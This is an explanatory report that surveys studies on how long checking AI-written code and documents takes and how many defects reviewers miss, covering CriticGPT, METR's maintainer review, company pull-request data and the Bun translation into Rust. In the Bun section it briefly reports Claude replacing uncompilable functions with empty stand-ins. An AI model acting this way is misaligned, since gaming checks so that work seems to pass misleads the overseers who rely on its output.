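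The 32 participants, software practitioners from 20 organisations, each reviewed four files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. To finish in time, they had to read at more than twice the 200 lines an hour recommended for careful human review. Each of seven segments carried the AI label for some participants but not others, so the researchers could compare how people read identical code. An eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at each segment.

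People looked at the code for longer when it had the label. The largest difference was on a 25-line segment, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On a six-line segment it added about 5 seconds, or a third, and on the shortest segments it made almost no difference. The 60% estimate has wide uncertainty because people read at very different speeds, and it covers only gaze time on that one segment, not the length of the whole review.

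The tracker also recorded how far each person's eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on jump length, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. They seem to have spent more time on it without scanning it more closely.

Some of the extra time may have come from reading the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, rather than from suspicion. The label included this instruction, while unlabelled code came with no such description. Fourteen participants said they used the instruction to understand the code or to check whether it did what someone had asked for. One engineer's gaze moved repeatedly between the instruction and the code. A human author's note explaining the code's purpose might have slowed reviewers in the same way.

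Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of the planted faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds were useful. They also compared two ways of presenting the same finished code. Nobody wrote the code from scratch, so the result doesn't show whether reviewing it was faster than writing it.

### When reviewers see the AI's repairs

Meta found another way AI can add to checking time. When a reviewer there comments on a change, the author normally makes the correction. To save the author time, Maddila and colleagues built a system that drafts the correction from the comment, but the first version also showed the AI's patch to the reviewer.

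In October and November 2024 the company ran a randomised trial to see whether the patches slowed reviews down. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, including waiting time, when reviewers could see AI patches. The researchers also measured how long reviewers had the change open, which is closer to checking time. The results table shows a 6.7% rise in this measure, although the text gives 5.5% here too. On a seven-minute review, 6.7% would be about 28 seconds.

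Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch before approving the change. Reviewers used to describe a problem and leave the author to solve it, but now they also checked a solution, which the author had to check again before using. Authors applied only about one in five of the patches they saw, so most of this effort went into patches that never entered the code.

The team then collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, so reviewers saw them only if they opened them. In a second trial, lasting about a month, active reviewing time rose 1.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Code changes spent about as long in review as before, and authors kept applying the AI's patches at about the same rate.

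Collapsing the patches solved the problem of reviewers' time, but the trial did not establish whether authors accepted faulty patches as a result. Authors may accept a faulty patch as readily as a good one, so a steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the reviewers' extra check was useless. The researchers also did not separately measure how long authors spent judging the patches or how long they would have needed to write the corrections themselves.

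### Comparisons with writing the same code

None of these experiments directly compares the time programmers take to write a piece of code with the time they take to check and correct an AI's version to the same standard. The trials at METR and Google come closest because they include unaided work, but they time whole tasks and don't separate checking from everything else a developer does. The remaining experiments measure what affects how long checking takes, but not how long the code takes to write.

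| Study | What it timed | Compared with | Result | Includes unaided writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | Activities in a short session with Copilot | Nothing | 22.4% of time spent verifying | No |
| Becker and colleagues | A developer's work on a whole task | Tasks without AI | 19% longer, or 24% in total hours | Yes |
| METR's second trial, as reported by Lijo | A developer's work on a whole task | Tasks without AI | 18% shorter, or 25% in total hours, for nine returning developers | Yes, but with selected tasks |
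| Paradis and colleagues | An engineer's work on one assigned task | Engineers without AI | About 21% shorter | Yes |
| Khojah and colleagues | Gaze on segments of code | The same code without an AI label | Up to 60% longer | No |
| Maddila and colleagues | Reviewers' active time on a change | Reviews without AI patches | 6.7% longer; no clear change once collapsed | No |

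## How many defects do reviewers miss in AI-written code?

There is little evidence on how many defects people miss in AI-written code. The closest measure to a detection rate comes from a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, in which paid reviewers found fewer planted bugs than AI models did. Other researchers have measured related outcomes, such as how often people using AI write insecure code, or how often a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's patch.

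### OpenAI's experiment with planted bugs

OpenAI pays contractors to judge ChatGPT's answers and trains the model on their judgements. McAleese and colleagues tested whether AI could help with this work when the answer is Python code. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on problems in code, and compared its reviews with those of contractors and of ordinary ChatGPT. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and date from mid-2024 or earlier.

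One of the bugs that contractors planted in ChatGPT's code replaced several separate lists with several references to a single list, so that changing one would change them all. Other contractors and the two models then reviewed the altered code and wrote down the problems they found.

Another contractor read the description of the planted bug and compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. This rater scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out that bug, and also scored whether it missed any other serious problem, included trivial complaints or described a problem that did not exist. No contractor rated their own reviews.

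The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes over each review. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (words and word fragments), probably a few dozen lines. Even allowing for the time spent writing comments, the reviewers worked far more slowly than the 200 lines an hour recommended for human-written code, so haste is unlikely to explain what they missed.

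Both models still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a bar chart, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. They attribute the gap mainly to people writing fewer comments. They think the next most important reason was that contractors sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some of the bugs. They also say that some people could surely outperform these models, since the contractors represent OpenAI's usual workforce and not the best reviewers available.

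A reviewer who complained about every line would catch every bug, so the detection rates are hard to interpret without the number of comments. In this experiment, reviews that made more claims were more likely both to catch the planted bug and to include a false alarm. The models invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one example, CriticGPT reported at least one nonexistent bug in an encryption function that a person had written. The models' higher detection rate therefore came with extra work for whoever had to sort the real bugs from the false ones.

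### People and the model together

In another part of the experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added their own.

Joint reviews by contractors and CriticGPT covered serious problems much more fully than reviews by people working alone, and about as fully as reviews by CriticGPT alone. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of unaided people. The contractors thus improved the AI's reviews mainly by removing bad comments. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the joint review to an unaided person's in 60% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's review to an unaided person's in 63%.

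Contractors did not remove every bad comment. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that reviewers sometimes made mistakes after seeing a problem the AI had invented.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for naturally occurring defects that reviewers had missed. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of which were not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the AI comments in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without AI comments, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because CriticGPT flagged the more suspicious answers, and some contractors may have believed false alarms.

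In a separate experiment on harder problems, contractors saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an early version of CriticGPT made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic didn't help because it had only one attempt at finding the bug, while they had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such problems. The result supports Leike's doubt that judging code remains easy when the reviewer cannot run it.

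All of these tests used short, self-contained code. A pull request may change several files, and a bug may come from how the changes interact. OpenAI's contractors did not have to find such bugs, and they had far more time per line than most reviewers spend.

### Security flaws and the writer's confidence

People who write code with an AI assistant have to judge its suggestions, and some early experiments compared their finished programs with those of people working unaided. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed the work of 33 people randomly assigned an assistant and 14 assigned to work without one. The assistant ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web and run their code.

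The participants wrote short programs for tasks with well-known security traps, such as encrypting a message or adding a name to a database. On four of the five scored tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. This suggests that they trusted the assistant too much, since people who wrongly believe their code is secure have little reason to keep checking it.

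The comparison usefully includes unaided work, but it does not show how often people catch defects, because an insecure program could result from a poor suggestion, a failure to notice its flaw, or the writer's own mistake. The groups were also small, and students who had never studied security may be easier to mislead than professionals.

A quick check can miss such a flaw. For example, one task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is in a folder named "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues later gave ChatGPT the same task, and its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". That check blocks a file in an unrelated folder, but it would also allow one in "/safedir_private". Someone who tried one file in "/safedir" and one in an unrelated folder might well conclude that the function worked. CriticGPT spotted the flaw, though it also overstated the severity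 of other issues in the same code.

Other early results were less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without one. Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their C task. A 2023 replication of an earlier test found that the share of insecure AI suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. These figures describe tools that are now several years old, so they are poor estimates of how often current models write insecure code. Even if newer models are more accurate, people may or may not still place too much confidence in the code they write.

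### Students repairing planted bugs

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students who knew to expect mistakes. The students were taking an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. In each session, a student attempted one small task, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, by describing it to the AI model GPT-4o-mini.

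The system ran the model's code against tests that the students could not see. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system prompted the same model to produce up to five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. One planted bug made the code count each negative number twice. For about 7% of first answers, all five versions were unusable and the student received the correct code.

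After a first answer with a planted bug, 90% of students' next attempts succeeded, compared with 51% after a natural bug. These attempts include both edits to the code and new requests to the AI. A new request counted as a success if the AI's next answer would have passed before the system planted another bug in it. The results for edits alone are therefore a closer measure of human repair. Among students who chose to edit the code, 92% got it working after a planted bug and 63% after a natural one. The median edit was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

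None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the tests had already detected the failure. The instructors had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them which test had failed. Students could edit and rerun the code until it passed. A professional approving a pull request often starts with code that has already passed its tests. They have to decide whether anything is wrong, and they get no signal when they have found the last bug. A student who fixed a known failure in a 20-line program might have approved the same program if nobody had said it was broken.

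Planted bugs aren't always easier than natural ones, and in OpenAI's experiment they were harder to find. In the study with the 92% and 63% figures, the system planted a bug only after the model had solved the task, so the student needed to undo just one small change. Natural bugs were most common on the harder tasks and often came from an unclear request. On the binary addition task, 93% of first answers contained a natural bug, compared with 33% on the task of counting negative numbers.

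### Which patches maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined natural defects. Four professional maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, for three open-source projects. The patches were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with an automated grader. Five models wrote them, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025).

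The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI, though they may have guessed, or recognised an old human patch. They reviewed on GitHub as usual, except that they could not run the projects' automated checks. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

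Maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had previously merged. Because the sample is small, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to 81%, but even at 81%, maintainers would reject nearly one in five.

Inconsistent judgement may explain why maintainers rejected some human patches that had already been merged. It's also possible that a project's standards had changed since the merge, or that the first reviewer missed real faults. The maintainers also lacked their usual tools. METR did not ask anyone to judge the same patch twice, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how consistently one person applies their own standards. The disagreements were often about finishing touches, and maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

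### Tests as a substitute for review

On average, the five models' patches passed the automated tests on about 56% of the problems, but maintainers would have accepted their patches for only about 21%. Maintainers therefore rejected about 63% of the AI patches that passed the tests. They also rejected 32% of the human patches, which the projects had already merged, so about half of the AI rejections would have occurred even at the human rejection rate.

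METR allows for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still fail review. The calculation assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human patches affected AI patches equally.

Passing the tests was therefore a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval. Maintainers judged that some passing patches did not properly solve the problem, and others broke unrelated code. Failing the tests was more informative. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed AI patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that tests can save reviewers from reading many bad patches, though reviewers still need to read the ones that pass.

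A model can appear much more capable when its work is judged by tests than by maintainers. Based on test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of solving a problem that would take a person about 50 minutes. That figure dropped to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. METR warns that both estimates are rough but considers the large gap between them robust.

### Why a rejection is not a detected bug

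Maintainers had to say whether they rejected each patch mainly because it did not do its job, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Poor quality included code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul argues that such judgements are ultimately the maintainer's opinion.

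An awkwardly written patch can count as a defect even if it works, but the 68% result shows how much that judgment can depend on who reviews the patch and when. METR's study provides neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate because METR had no list of the bugs in the patches. The maintainers' decisions can't replace that list, since maintainers may reject a patch as a matter of taste or miss bugs in one they accept.

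METR's study also doesn't compare AI and human developers on equal terms, because the AI models had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality complaints. It also asked maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. METR's account of the study omits their answers, which would allow a direct comparison of review time with estimated writing time.

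### How defects in AI code differ

Reviewers who learned on human code may look for the wrong things if AI makes different mistakes. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. They took functions from over 17,000 GitHub projects, removed each function's written description, and gave it to ChatGPT and two other AI models as a prompt. They then checked the human and AI versions with tools that search for suspicious patterns without running the code.

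The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, averaging about seven fewer lines per sample. It more often contained unused parts and leftover debugging code. The human code had more complicated logic and more problems that would make it hard to maintain. In Python, the AI models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the human developers, but in Java they produced about 22,000 more.

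AI code contained more security vulnerabilities in both languages, including passwords or keys written directly into the code and flaws that let an attacker run commands. Simpler code may be easier to read, but reviewers have trouble finding security flaws. Developers hired by Edmundson and colleagues to review human-written code found only about a third of its known vulnerabilities.

The counts are warnings from automated tools, not confirmed failures. Some are for code that works but has too many nested steps. The tools also generally cannot detect whether a function does what someone asked for, so one that calculates the wrong total could pass without a warning. The human code may also have had an advantage, since developers had already published it and may have tested or reviewed it, while the AI code was a first draft written without access to the rest of the project.

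### Detection rates for current models

None of these studies measures how many known defects professional reviewers find in code from a current AI model. OpenAI's experiment comes closest, but its models are more than two years old and its contractors reviewed short answers. Professionals reviewing a 2026 model's pull request could find a larger or smaller share of the defects than those contractors did.

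OpenAI argued in its 2024 summary that a model's mistakes become subtler as the model gets more accurate. If so, reviewers could miss a larger share of defects even as fewer defects get past them overall. Suppose the share of drafts with a defect fell from 30% to 10%, and the share of those drafts that reviewers caught fell from 70% to 40%. Defective drafts that got past review would drop from 9% to 6% of all drafts. Researchers would need to measure both rates on the same code to find out whether this is happening.

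| Defects | Study | Source of the code | Who judged it | Result | Detection rate for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2024 or earlier, altered by contractors | Paid contractors | People caught substantially fewer bugs than either AI model | Yes, but shown only on a chart |
| Planted | Pădurean and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | Students, after a failed test | 92% of those who edited the code fixed it | No, measures repair |
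| Natural | McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2024 or earlier | Paid contractors, with and without CriticGPT | Raters preferred joint reviews to unaided ones 60% of the time | No, measures preference |
| Natural | Perry and colleagues | People with or without Codex, 2022 | Researchers | More insecure solutions with AI on four of five tasks | No, measures finished work |
| Natural | Pădurean and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | Students, after a failed test | 63% of those who edited the code fixed it | No, measures repair |
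| Natural | METR | Five AI models, 2024 to 2025, and human developers | Four maintainers | Accepted about 37% of AI patches that passed tests and 68% of human patches | No, measures acceptance |
| Natural | Cotroneo and colleagues | Three AI models and human developers | Automated tools | More security warnings for AI code in both languages | No human reviewers |

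## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the code?

A developer working alone can decide how carefully to check each AI draft. In an organisation, a colleague usually reviews the finished change too, and that colleague doesn't gain any time when AI helps the author write code faster. If developers open twice as many pull requests, the organisation has to find more reviewers, have existing reviewers spend more time on reviews, shorten each review, or merge some changes without review.

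### A company that doubled its pull requests

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed such an increase at one company that sells software to other businesses. Their November 2026 revision of a July paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could use the company's AI coding tools without limit.

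The company reached the goal in April 2026, the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, AI tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were.

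| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, faster than their share of the total, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had before the increase, 11 had no human review. It later had about 310, of which roughly 99 had none. The doubled load includes these unreviewed pull requests, so the number each reviewer actually looked at probably rose by closer to 60%.

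The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve silently because they read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, and AI reviewers may have already raised points that people used to raise. But He and colleagues had no record of how long anyone spent reading, so they could not tell which approvals followed a careful review.

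Pull requests that one company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. The AI-labelled pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of review. The extra 20% includes waiting time, so it does not measure how long reviewers spent checking the code.

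The company shortened waiting times by letting more pull requests bypass human review. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and that figure then fell. Among merged pull requests that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure rose from 63 hours before the increase to 114 hours at the peak, and was still 73 hours in 2026.

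### What merges and reverts can miss

Because they had no count of defects, He and colleagues looked for signs of trouble in the records. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. The author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that these authors were busier in general rather than having more mistakes to repair.

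These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but smaller declines could easily go undetected. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so if they become more lenient, faulty code merges along with good code and the rate still looks good.

A revert happens only when someone notices a defect and decides to withdraw the change, so defects that developers repair instead are not counted. Reverts also fell as a share of pull requests even though their number grew. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their previous level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

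The follow-up measure does not count fixes by a colleague or bugs that surface after two weeks. Bug fixes of all kinds per developer grew to 2.6 times their previous level, faster than pull requests as a whole. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. None of the measures would detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

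### Whether AI caused the changes

Developers at the company chose when to start using AI tools and how much to use them, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This comparison is fair only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as those colleagues' output. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

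On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and by about 46% in total at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%, and the two strictest gave results that chance could plausibly explain. The researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase. They also regard the company as close to a best case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending.

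The evidence that AI changed the reviewing is weaker. It comes from a single company over time, with no comparison to a similar company that didn't use AI. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review was due to a management decision. Another company with as many pull requests could have kept a human review for each one and accepted longer queues.

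### How much of the extra code reaches a release

If reviewers limit how much code an organisation can use, finished software should increase less than coding does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The version dated 27 May 2026 matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

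One study estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Developers using all three made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (the packaged versions that users install).

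Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. To see what that means, suppose that code and human effort matter equally and both start at 1. The output of a stage is then

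output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With equal weights on code and effort, doubling the code without adding effort raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but an elasticity of substitution this low caps the gain from extra code whatever the weights are.

Review is one candidate for the limiting stage, but the study does not single it out. Some of the drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, comes after developers open a pull request, when code is reviewed but also tested and releases are planned and launched. A larger drop, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits, comes before colleagues normally review the code. The researchers inferred the shortage of human effort from the pattern of output and did not time any reviewers. Part of the drop between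 pull requests and releases may also come from how developers package their work, since a team that publishes once a month can put twice as many changes into each release without publishing more often.

Customer demand may be another limit, since faster review would not by itself get more people to use new apps. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them in the apps' first three months.

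At the company that He and colleagues studied, queues lengthened as the number of pull requests grew, which is more direct evidence that review can delay work. Merged pull requests still more than doubled, which shows that scarce reviewing time need not limit output if an organisation accepts less human review. Measuring output alone would not have revealed the change in scrutiny.

### Review in open-source projects

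Public projects help show whether one company's experience is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined repositories (shared project folders) from 224 organisations that develop AI software publicly. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026.

About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a review from another person, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific AI users whose work often went unreviewed could account for it. The typical contributor who used AI may have had as much of their work reviewed as anyone else.

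The review rate was much lower for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call these "fleet operators" and assume that they use automation. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests at the lowest point. In projects active throughout, the figure was about 40% in a typical quarter. The rate for such accounts was already about 50% in early 2024, so agents cannot explain the whole gap. The definition also depends only on volume, so some of these people may not have been running agents at all.

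Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand changed lines fell by 64% on pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% on the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers may have been paying less attention to each line, or the additional code may have been simpler and given them less to comment on.

The fall among changes counted as human-written is hard to interpret because AI use often leaves no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of it in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study and treat that as a minimum. If many of the others also contained AI-written code, the comparison would understate any difference between how people review AI-written and human-written code.

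*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. In these conversations, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over code from AI agents than over human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The study counted code as AI-written only if an agent's account had opened the pull request, so the human-written group could include AI code that developers submitted under their own names.

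The 11.8% figure is compatible with the company records, where AI-authored pull requests went through no more rounds of review than others. The company figure counts rounds for a whole pull request, while Zhong and colleagues counted exchanges about specific lines, and a reviewer can ask several more questions within one round. Neither count measures working time. A conversation exists only if someone comments, so conversations could get longer even while more changes receive no comments at all.

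Adding AI reviewers doesn't remove all of this work, because someone still has to judge their suggestions. In the same projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. These rates don't measure whether AI reviewers find defects that people miss, since a developer can reject a suggested repair and still fix the problem.

### A million lines in eleven days

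AI systems can write code far faster than people can practically read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on the translation at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success.

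At the 200 lines an hour recommended for careful review, reading 535,496 lines once would take about 2,700 hours. About 30 people would have to read eight hours a day to finish within the 11 days. But the change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. At 1,800 working hours a year each, that is 5,400 hours, so one careful reading would take between half and nearly all of that time. That share is far above the 6% estimated for an ordinary program, partly because translating a finished program leaves out most of the design work. The 5,400 hours is based on one person's guess, since nobody did the translation by hand.

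Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests instead of reading all the code. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. On one platform they made more than 1.3 million checks. He merged the translation only after it passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Most new software has no earlier version to copy and no comparable set of tests ready before the work starts.

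At least two further copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They were told to look for reasons it was wrong, and they saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, also rejects many memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler does not enforce all of these checks.

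Sumner still did some checking himself. He read many parts of the two versions side by side, monitored the AI reviewers' work, and changed the instructions when he saw a recurring fault. At one stage, Claude was substituting empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours. He does not say how many hours he spent reading or what share of the code he read.

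At least 19 new defects got past all of these checks, and the team later fixed them. One came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig, the line checked a condition and also performed a step needed to refresh web pages during development. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version that users receive, so the step ran only in the version developers use for debugging. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation.

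The 19 defects are only those that people had found by July 2026. People may have found more since, because the translation was already widely used. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy.

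## What does checking cost when a document can be compared with its source?

When Sumner used AI to translate Bun into Rust, he could run the old program's tests on the new version. Documents don't come with tests, but a reviewer can compare some of them with a source. A table of trial results comes from published papers, a doctor's note from a conversation, and a translation from a text in another language. A source should make checking faster, because the reviewer can look up the right answer instead of working it out. How much time it saves depends on how long the lookups take and whether the reviewer notices what is missing from the draft.

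### Data tables drawn from papers

A systematic review collects the studies on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and combines their results. Before combining them, researchers copy facts from each study into a standard table, such as the number of patients, their ages and the outcomes. This step is called data extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing it in six ongoing systematic reviews.

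People did all the work in the human-only process, while in the AI-assisted process Anthropic's Claude filled in the table from the paper and a person then verified the entries. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the lead author's slides (Gartlehner, 2025), describes this as replacing one human. The teams used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024, so current models may make fewer errors.

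Both processes covered the same 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. A data element is a single entry, such as the average age in a treatment group. Adjudicators compared the two versions of each entry without knowing which process had produced which. They counted the versions as agreeing if both stated the same fact, even in different words, and 77.2% of entries agreed. For the rest, they checked the journal article, decided what was correct and graded any error. An error was major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion when left uncorrected.

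| | Human-only | AI draft, verified by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per study | 125 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Incorrect data | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Major errors | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Fabricated data | 0.5% | 0.8% |

This is strong evidence that checking against a source can take little time, because it comes from real reviews and covers both time and accuracy. It also includes the defect rate of work done without AI, judged blind, which is the comparison Lijo recommends. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, making it about 1.5 times as fast, with slightly fewer errors overall and about as many major ones. Without the human-only column, its 9% error rate might look like a reason to give up on AI. Of the four types of error in the table, only fabricated data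 was more common with AI.

The average study supplied 148 data elements, so an error rate of 9% means about 13 incorrect table entries per study, and 11% means about 16. Both processes left about four major errors per study.

The true error rates are probably higher, because the adjudicators looked up only the entries on which the two processes differed and would have missed any error common to both. The gap between 9.0% and 11.0% is also less certain than it seems. The published margins of error are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 entries were independent, but one confusing paper can cause many errors.

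Gartlehner and colleagues also say that it took judgement to grade the errors and that it was difficult to track time consistently. The time saved seems to have varied a lot between reviews. In Gartlehner's breakdown, the median time appears to have fallen from 113 minutes to 45 in a review on preventing tobacco use, but risen from 60 to 85 in one on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery.

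### Verifying compared with extracting

The 41 minutes is a saving on the whole process, so it doesn't show how long verifying takes compared with extracting. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* comes closer to measuring this. The AI system took 26.6 seconds to extract the data from a paper, and the total with human review was under 14 minutes. That was 22 minutes faster than human extraction, which must have taken about 36 minutes, so checking took less than 40% as long as extracting the data by hand. The AI's entries matched a person's about 90% of the time, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it doesn't show how many errors the human review missed.

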